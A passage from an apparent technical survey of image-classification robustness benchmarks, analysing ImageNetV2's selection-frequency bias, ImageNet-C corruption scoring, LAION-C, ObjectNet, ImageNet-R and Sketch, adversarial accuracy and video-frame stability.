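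It is as if part of the new test set had come from the search results without filtering. With α = β = 2, the average s is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for ImageNet. With ten workers per image, the ImageNet average gets a weight of 10/14 and the candidate average gets 4/14, so the new set averages 0.571 instead of 0.6. With 40 workers it averages 0.591. More votes shrink the bias, but no finite number removes it.

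### Measuring the images again

Engstrom and colleagues tested for this bias by collecting new votes on the images. They mixed all of ImageNetV2 with part of the original validation set in the same grids and showed them to new workers until 40 people had judged each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the first experiment, ImageNetV2 had been ahead by 2 points (73% against 71%). The new averages avoid the bias because the new votes played no part in choosing the images.

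Both averages are much higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much and only admitted workers with a good record. One might worry that the different workforce also created the gap between the two sets. That seems unlikely, since the workers could not tell which set an image came from. The group also found signs of the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected:

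- When they repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the votes were responsible.
- When they matched on five votes and kept the others aside, the votes used for matching overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by 2 to 3 points.
- When they first used the votes they had kept aside to remove weak candidates and then matched as before, the models' accuracy went up, although the chosen images looked no better on the votes used for matching.

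What remained was to translate the difference in selection frequency into accuracy. For this they estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same selection frequencies as the original ones:

adjusted accuracy = sum over all s of (accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with frequency s) × (share of original images with frequency s)

Adjusting for selection frequency using the 40 votes directly cuts the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still noisy, so this correction is too small. The jackknife, a standard statistical method that estimates the remaining bias by recalculating the result with one annotator left out at a time, gives a drop of 4.6 points. The group's preferred method fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to the way accuracy depends on them, and leaves a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Selection frequency therefore accounts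 for about half of the original drop by the crudest of the three estimates and about 70% by the preferred one.

The models are 11.7 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. Engstrom and colleagues do not dispute this, and they agree that models are sensitive to selection frequency. But this gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model would lose on fresh images from the original distribution, because ImageNetV2's images are harder. The new workers were less willing to accept them as examples of their class, so people also notice the difference.

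The correction also weakens the argument against adaptive overfitting. It lowers the slope of the line in the same group's data from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 1 means that gains on the old images carry over in full to new ones, but the interval extends down to 0.92, at which 8% of every gain would be lost. The data are therefore compatible with mild adaptive overfitting, and they no longer give much support to the claim that newer models have an extra advantage on new images.

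### Photographs with several objects

Another possible explanation for the lower scores on ImageNetV2 is that it contains more photographs than the original that show several classes but have only one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that models' top-1 accuracy is much lower on such photographs, but that the difference nearly disappears when naming any of the objects counts as correct. In 650 of the study's 2,156 multi-object images, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. Having more of these photographs would lower models' scores even if the models were no worse at recognising objects.

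Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested this on 315 models. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When they accepted any valid label, the difference shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and was below 1 point for 78 models. They conclude that single-label scoring causes most of the drop.

The weak point is that the two sets of labels come from different projects. By their count, about 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the original validation images. The original images have the ReaL labels of Beyer and colleagues, while the ImageNetV2 labels come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which Anzaku wrote with other co-authors. ReaL includes few extra labels, and ReImageNet found several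 valid classes in about twice as many of the same images. If the ImageNetV2 labels include more of the valid classes, an answer there is more likely to count as correct, which narrows the accuracy gap regardless of what the images contain.

Anzaku and colleagues themselves cite a fairer comparison. Vaishaal Shankar, one of the makers of ImageNetV2, and his colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each set in a single study. They found several valid labels in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones, a difference of 4.4 points with a margin of error of about 4 points. If this difference is accurate, the additional multi-label images can account for at most 4.4 points of the drop, and only if models got nearly all of them wrong. Their contribution is probably closer to 1 or 2 points.

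Anzaku and colleagues also use a stricter measure. If an image has three valid labels, they check how well the model's three highest-ranked classes match them. They then average the scores across groups of images with the same number of labels. On this measure the gap is 0 to 6 points. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because each group has the same weight, so the 161 original images with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one. The formula printed in the paper also cannot have produced the results. It counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, most of which are correctly absent from any prediction, so it would put almost every model above 98%, but the paper reports 74.5% for the best model on artificial pictures composed of up to nine objects.

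Even so, when they compare images with the same number of labels, the typical model matches the full set of labels less well on ImageNetV2 than on the original images for most label counts. Their closing statement that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 is therefore stronger than their data support.

### The remaining gap

The two explanations may overlap, so subtracting both effects from the drop could count part of it twice. A photograph in which the labelled object is small and surrounded by others could have both a low selection frequency and several valid labels. None of these studies measured both effects on the same images with the same annotators.

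Engstrom and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the 3.6 points that their correction leaves unexplained. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the correction's model ignores. Workers' standards may also have changed between the original voting and 2018. Workers from both periods approved the original images, whereas only the later group had to approve the new ones, so the original images could be easier even at the same measured selection frequency. Accounting for both effects would shrink the unexplained part, but the second is hard to measure without knowing more about how the original workers judged images.

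The remainder is some mixture of adaptive overfitting and real differences between the photographs, such as smaller objects or more unusual poses. Separating the two would require images from the original collection that researchers had never used for testing. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet and recommended that the makers of future datasets keep one hidden for several years.

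## Altered images: corruptions and worst-case perturbations

It is still unclear how ImageNetV2's photographs differ from the originals. Altering the validation images by computer avoids this problem, because researchers know exactly what they changed. They can apply general damage such as noise or blur and measure a model's average accuracy. They can also measure a particular model's worst-case accuracy by searching for the small change that harms it most.

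### How ImageNet-C is made

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that imitate 15 common kinds of image damage:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise (coloured specks)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
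- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes in five severities. Where possible the programs add random variation, so every image gets its own cloud of fog.

The benchmark measures how models perform on types of damage absent from their training data, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on its 15 corruptions. They supplied four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

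### Corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet. Let E be a model's top-1 error on one corruption, averaged over the five severities, and E₀ its error on the unaltered images. A and A₀ are the same figures for AlexNet. Then

corruption error = E / A

relative corruption error = (E − E₀) / (A − A₀)

Averaging these over the 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE. Lower is better for both, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

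With JPEG compression, ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. Compression raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 60.7% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 46.7%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 46.7 / 60.7, or 77%, while its relative corruption error is (46.7 − 23.9) / (60.7 − 43.5), or about 133%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but compression raises its error rate by more percentage points.

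| Model | Error on unaltered images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better accuracy overall. This conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Their figures imply that AlexNet loses an average of 35 points across the 15 corruptions and ResNet-50 loses 37. But AlexNet started with only 56.5% accuracy, so it keeps about 37% of its original accuracy, while ResNet-50 keeps about 51%. The later ResNeXt models improved on both measures.

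### Stability under small changes: ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P, from the same paper, tests whether a model's answer stays the same while an image changes slightly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is how often the model's top answer changes from one frame to the next. For noise, each frame is compared with the unaltered image instead. The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's.

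As the images gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's predictions differed in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. This measure doesn't use the correct labels, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction throughout counts as perfectly stable.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to clean up the image first, but this can backfire. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program before classification, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Most successful remedies change the training images instead, which researchers call data augmentation. (Adding stylized versions of the training images, for instance, lowered the mCE to 69.3%.)

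*AugMix* (2019) starts from simple operations such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colours. Applying many of them in a row makes an image unrecognisable, so AugMix applies several short random chains of operations to copies of the image and blends the results in a weighted average. This gives varied images that still look like the original. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the model's predicted probabilities for different versions of the same image diverge.

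DeepAugment alters each training image by passing it through a neural network that normally reproduces its input, while randomly distorting the network's internal calculations. The output still shows the object, but with odd colours, smears or textures that would be hard to program by hand.

A different approach leaves the training alone and adjusts the model when it meets the damaged images. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the values that pass through them:

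normalized value = (value − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those values over the training images. Fog or low contrast shifts the values, so the stored μ and σ no longer fit. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) therefore re-estimates them from the test images, which needs no labels. With n test images, the new mean is

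μ = N/(N + n) × training mean + n/(N + n) × test mean

where N sets how much the old estimate counts. The method improved the mCE of 25 architectures, often by around 10 points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, used the same idea, for which they found a few dozen images sufficient. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

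Adjusting batch normalization to the test images requires a batch of images with similar damage. A single photograph, or a mixture of foggy and noisy ones, gives a poor estimate of the normalization statistics. Scores obtained this way are also not comparable with those of a model that was not adjusted using the test images. Most vision transformers, which include many of today's strongest models, have no batch normalization to adjust.

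### Augmentations that resemble the test

A model may still train on images that resemble the 15 corruptions when the corruptions themselves are left out of training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of an augmentation that shifts copies of an image sideways and overlays them, which looks much like motion blur. Models trained with this augmentation did better on motion blur, even though their training did not include the motion blur corruption itself.

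To measure such resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network, which turns each image into a vector. They described each alteration by the average change it causes in this vector. They defined the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption as the distance from the corruption to the closest of many randomly sampled augmentations. They used the closest one because a few similar training examples seem to be enough to keep the error low. In one experiment, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, smaller distances went with lower error for most corruptions.

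Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar. They made 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C by their measure, and set the severities so that both sets would be equally hard for a normally trained model. The table shows errors for ResNet-50 models. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
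|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

More than half of the gain from AugMix and DeepAugment carries over to the new corruptions, but almost none of the gain from Patch Gaussian does. The new set does not seem to be harder in general, since five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation had similar or lower errors on it, with changes from +1.1 to −3.4 points.

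The gains are also very uneven. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on one kind of noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. An average over 10 or 15 corruptions therefore depends heavily on which ones it includes. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, as researchers do with images. They consider the four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

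### LAION-C: new distortions for models trained on web images

It is almost impossible to keep ImageNet-C's corruptions out of training data taken from the web, which is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of these corruptions and easily found matching pictures. A high ImageNet-C score might therefore show that a model has seen such corruptions before, rather than that it copes well with unfamiliar ones.

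They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image from short, slightly slanted strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
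- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens the cells of a grid in alternation.

The group applied these at five strengths to 273 validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 distorted images.

LAION-C's distortions do seem less familiar than ImageNet-C's, since LAION-C is further from LAION by a standard measure of the distance between image collections (about 70, against 40 for ImageNet-C). Models are also less accurate on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence, because a familiar distortion can still be hard. The group did not train a model without the damaged web images, so the study does not establish how much those images contribute to high ImageNet-C scores.

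The distortions leave enough information to recognise most of the objects. After fine-tuning on training images with the same distortions, a large vision transformer improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model only to check that the task is solvable, since testing a model on distortions it was trained on does not measure its robustness to new ones.

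#### The comparison with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, from older ResNets to large models trained on web data, and two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. Students who performed well earned a small bonus.

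| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | Best vision model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% |

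The best vision model overall, a version of EVA, scored 67.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, scored 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. The best observers' 55.2% is the average of the six figures above it. It probably combines several people, because each student apparently saw only two of the distortions. Even so, the best models match or beat the best observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier.

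The lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, EVA-02 and the best observers are practically tied, averaging 63.3% and 64.0%. The lead on stickers and geometric shapes is hard to interpret. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models get many of these images right from what remains of the background. A model that guesses "boat" from a strip of water is using the evidence well but has not recognised a boat. The luminance checkerboard hides nothing, so the models' large lead there is better evidence of robust recognition.

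### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

The gap in accuracy had been closing for some time. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including noisy pictures, silhouettes and sketches. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, and the amount of training data mattered more than the architecture. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a masking pattern, which limits how much the brain can process the image. LAION-C gives people much more viewing time, so it is less likely that they do worse than models only because they are rushed.

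Equal accuracy does not mean that two observers fail on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 80% of images and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

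Geirhos and colleagues found that models make different errors from people but often the same errors as each other, even when their training differs a lot. In LAION-C, the error consistency between models and people was at most about 0.45. We can't tell whether this is low compared with how well people agree with each other, because each image was shown to only one person.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, supply this baseline by reanalysing the data of Geirhos and colleagues, in which several people saw the same images. They object to averaging over distortions of very different difficulty, and to using AlexNet as the yardstick, which they consider arbitrary. They instead rank each distortion by its effect on people:

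difficulty score = (mean human score on distorted images − mean human score on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

The scores are accuracies on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A more negative score means a harder distortion. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than chance. Xu and colleagues leave out the hardest group because agreement between observers who are guessing is uninformative.

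The errors of convolutional networks (the older type, such as ResNets) were more like people's than those of vision transformers trained on images alone when distortions were moderate, but less like people's when distortions were severe. CLIP-style models were the most consistently human-like. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The study had only four participants per condition and its models were not recent, but the finding fits the earlier ones.

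Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a model easier to predict and trust. This is plausible for someone who has to rely on the model alone. But if a person checks its answers, errors unlike a human's can be an advantage, because people are more likely to notice mistakes they would not have made themselves.

### Generated images and re-photographed images

ImageNet-C's snow is a pattern laid over a photograph, and it does not settle on the ground or cover the object. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use an image generator to make such changes more realistic and still gradual. For each class and each kind of change, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that captures the difference between, say, "whippet" and "whippet in snow". The generator's weights become

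new weights = original weights + s × adapter

At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and a larger s adds more snow. The adapter stays off during the early steps of image generation, which fix the overall layout, so the dog looks roughly the same as s increases. The published set has 14 changes of weather and style at five strengths.

Gradually changing an image can show a model's failure point, the smallest strength s at which the model misclassifies the image. A model that fails only in heavy snow may be preferable to one that fails in light snow, even if their average accuracy is the same. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers varied with both the type and the strength of the change.

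The generator can also fail. At high strengths, the picture may no longer show the class at all, and the classifier is then wrongly marked as having made an error. Dünkel and colleagues therefore remove suspect images automatically, using models not trained on ImageNet. In a hand-labelled sample, this filter wrongly removed 12% of the good images and caught 88% of the bad ones, so some of the recorded failures will still be the generator's.

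Simple corruptions can nevertheless help predict failures under real damage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, used photographs that other researchers had taken of ImageNet images on a screen or on paper. They wanted to predict which of the images that a model had originally got right it would now get wrong. They ranked the images by the probability that the model gave the true class under 18 synthetic corruptions, averaged over all of them. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. A ranking by the model's confidence on the unaltered image found 58% and 36%, so the corruptions add something, but much of the information was available without them. (Whether a model that does better on corruptions also does better on new photographs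 is a separate question.)

### Worst-case perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody has computed to make a particular model fail. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may do. On ImageNet, the usual one allows the attacker full knowledge of the model and a change of at most 4/255 in every colour value of every pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this is four steps up or down, which people can hardly see. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change:

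average-case accuracy = average over corruptions c of the share of images with f(c(x)) = y

worst-case accuracy = share of images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ whose entries are all between −4/255 and 4/255

Here f(x) is the model's answer for image x, and y is the label. Nobody can try every perturbation δ, so the RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The resulting scores are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures.

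Ordinary models score close to zero on this test. Most models on the leaderboard have gone through adversarial training, which means training on such perturbed images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports an average robust accuracy of 46.7% for its 30 ImageNet models, ranging from about 26% to about 64%. The top value is approximate because some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. These models average 73.1% on unaltered images, 8.5 points less than normally trained models of matching architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested some of the same models on 1,000 validation images. One of them, a ConvNeXt, fell from 75.0% on unaltered images to 53.6% under AutoAttack.

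Resistance to worst-case changes does not reliably carry over to random ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained, the more accuracy it lost on randomly degraded images. Such models lost about 50% of their accuracy when the images were rotated by 90 degrees. Conversely, a defence that fails against worst-case changes can still help with ordinary ones. Other researchers had already broken a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, but it made the model's predictions change about 41% less often under ordinary small changes.

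## New photographs, drawings and video frames

Adding noise or blur to a photograph doesn't change the object's pose, its surroundings or the camera angle, so researchers need new images to test whether these affect accuracy. Some teams paid people to photograph objects in specified ways, while others collected drawings or took frames from videos.

### ObjectNet

People mostly post photographs online because they like how the pictures look, so the chairs in them stand upright and the plates are in kitchens. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such regularities by choosing at random how each object should be photographed. They hired 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes.

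A worker picked an object from ten suggestions, given in words so that no example picture would influence the choice. A phone app then specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The app showed the rotation as a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker lined up the object with the box on the camera screen. Workers could usually match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

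Each photograph's label therefore came from the request given to the worker, and people then checked every image. They rejected only clear violations, so that hard images would stay in, and kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. In 23% of cases, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object.

The pose, room and viewpoint vary in ObjectNet's images, but the object is usually near the centre and rarely hidden. All the objects are household items that a person can safely move. The dataset's licence forbids training on the images, and each image has a red border one pixel wide, which helps researchers find copies in other datasets.

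Barbu and colleagues tested six models, from AlexNet to PNASNet. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the models' accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's images than on ImageNet's, and ResNet-152 scored only 29% on ObjectNet. Newer models did better on both sets, but the gap did not close. In a small pilot, seven people named the objects with about 95% accuracy.

The group attributed much of the drop to the variation in room, rotation and viewpoint. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. Average accuracy was 15 percentage points higher in the best rooms than in the worst. The same calculation gave a gap of 20 points for rotations and 15 for viewpoints.

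This method exaggerates the effects. With about 160 images per class, each of the four rooms has only about 40, and ranking such small groups after seeing the results would produce a gap of roughly 12 points even if the room made no difference. For viewpoints, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points. The overall drop is real, but these figures are weak evidence about its causes, especially the figures for rooms.

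Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their ban on training and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 8 ObjectNet images per class. This raised its accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and 64 images per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, training on 8 images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points, so they attributed the low accuracy on ObjectNet to the unusual poses and settings rather than the general look of the photographs. The comparison is loose because ResNet-152 had already been trained on these classes, which left less to gain from a few examples, and because retraining only the last layer cannot change which visual features the network detects.

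### How much of the drop is due to clutter

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the models had been trained to name a single object, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six models on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole images, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%.

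However, Borji's scores on whole images were lower than the published ones, and he could not find out why because the original code was unavailable. Cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points compared with the published scores. He estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to those scores, a gap of at least 15 would remain. Borji (2021) later found that replacing the box with the object's exact outline improves accuracy further.

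Borji also found wrong labels and objects that people can hardly recognise, such as a printer in dim light. He cropped only the ObjectNet images. Cropping might help on ImageNet too, in which case clutter would explain less of the difference between the two sets than his figures suggest.

ObjectNet's makers maintain that their images are hard for models but not for people. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) said that people did not find ObjectNet significantly harder than ImageNet. They acknowledged that CLIP-style models had narrowed the gap, but considered much of the dataset unsolved.

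Mayo, Cummings and colleagues published the full evidence in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023). They cropped 4,771 images from the two datasets around the object and showed each one for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Participants then chose the object's class from 50 options. An image's minimum viewing time, a measure of its difficulty, was the shortest time at which at least half of the participants chose correctly.

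People were about equally accurate on both datasets. Models were worse on ObjectNet, and the gap was larger on images that people needed longer to recognise. In the laboratory, people who had 10 seconds were right nearly every time. The experiment shows that ObjectNet's objects, including those in odd poses, are no harder for people to recognise. It can't show whether people find the full ObjectNet scenes harder, because cropping also removes clutter. Clutter probably accounts for part of the models' drop, and unusual poses and unusual examples of each class probably account for much of the rest.

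### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-R contains "renditions" of objects, such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys, rather than photographs of them. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) searched mainly Flickr, using queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that showed the class, and graduate students then removed those with wrong or multiple labels.

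The set has only 200 classes because some ImageNet classes have few renditions (strawberries are easier to find than radiators) and others are too alike. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier in a cartoon. The classes stay the same as in ImageNet, but texture, colour, shape and background can all change at once, so one cannot tell from a low score which change caused it.

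ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet's validation images from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56 points. Some of the training methods from *The Many Faces of Robustness* show why the gap should not be read on its own:

| ResNet-50 training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
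| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap between its error rates on photographs and renditions, but only because its error rate on photographs is more than three times that of the ordinary model. It also makes more mistakes on renditions than the ordinary model does. DeepAugment and AugMix reduce errors on renditions and barely change errors on photographs.

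ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected the images by searching the web for sketches of each class and removing unsuitable results by hand. When Hendrycks and colleagues reused these drawings in ImageNet-R, they left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the class "pirate ship", which had been collected incorrectly. Because the two sets share images, similar results on both are not independent evidence.

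Wang and colleagues made the sketches to test a training method that discourages a network from identifying objects by small patches of colour or texture. The method raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches only from 12.0% to 13.1%. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) achieved a larger gain by passing the training images through random filters, which change textures but largely preserve shapes. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 18.1%, which is still very low.

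### Whether recognising drawings is part of the task

ImageNet's makers told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A supervised model trained on ImageNet has seen few drawings, and its training doesn't teach it to give a drawing of a lighthouse the same label as a photo of one. In some uses the labels should differ. A driving system, for example, should not treat a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus as a pedestrian.

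Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless consider renditions a fair test of how well a model generalises, because people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Some other primates can also recognise shapes in line drawings. A model that had learned the shape of a lighthouse should recognise at least some drawings of one. The "photos only" rule was also not applied strictly. The "triceratops" class can only contain physical models and pictures, and the validation images that GoogLeNet got wrong in the comparison with people included drawings and toys.

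A low score on sketches is good evidence that a model relies on cues missing from sketches, but much weaker evidence that it will fail on new photographs, where those cues are usually present. For CLIP-style models, a high score on sketches is as ambiguous as a high score on ImageNet-C, because their web training images include many captioned drawings.

### How a shorter class list raises accuracy

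When a test set covers only 200 classes, evaluators usually ignore the model's scores for the other 800. This makes the task easier. Suppose a model sees a cartoon lighthouse and gives these probabilities, with the rest spread over other classes:

| Class | Probability | Among the 200? |
|---|---|---|
| Water tower | 0.40 | No |
| Lighthouse | 0.35 | Yes |
| Castle | 0.05 | Yes |

The model wrongly predicts "water tower" when choosing among all 1,000 classes, but correctly predicts "lighthouse" when limited to 200. Shortening the list cannot lower accuracy, because the correct class is always on it. The accuracy of random guessing also rises, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

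ResNet-50's error on the ImageNet validation images is 23.9% with all 1,000 classes and 7.9% with only the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Having fewer classes explains only part of this difference, because the 200 were also chosen to be easy to tell apart. The model's error on ImageNet-R's renditions is 63.9%, and comparing that with 23.9% instead of 7.9% would make the drop in accuracy look 16 points smaller than it is.

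This kind of comparison is still common. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, list zero-shot accuracies for a CLIP model of 66.7% on ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes and the ImageNet-R score only 200, so the higher ImageNet-R score doesn't show that the model classifies cartoons and origami more accurately than photographs. The paper also reports an average drop of 9.5 points across four test sets, two of which (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) have 200 classes. The drop would be larger if the class lists matched.

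### Neighbouring video frames

A classifier's answer can change from "dog" to "cat" and back across video frames in which the object looks practically the same. Slight movement, blur or compression can be enough to cause this. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), led by Vaishaal Shankar, measured the effect with the ImageNet-Vid-Robust test set.

The frames come from ImageNet-Vid, a set of labelled videos with 30 broad classes such as "dog" and "bicycle". Each class corresponds to one or more ImageNet classes, so any breed counts as "dog". For each chosen frame, called the anchor, the group took up to ten frames before it and ten after. Reviewers removed frames that looked noticeably different from the anchor, so the object and scene stay nearly constant within each set.

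The test has two scores:

anchor accuracy = share of anchors that the model classifies correctly

worst-frame accuracy = share of anchors for which the model classifies the anchor and all its neighbours correctly

A model that gets 20 of 21 frames right is 95% accurate on that stretch of video, but the stretch counts as a failure when measuring worst-frame accuracy. For the typical model tested, worst-frame accuracy was about 16 points below anchor accuracy. This resembles an adversarial test, except that the worst case comes from a small set of real frames.

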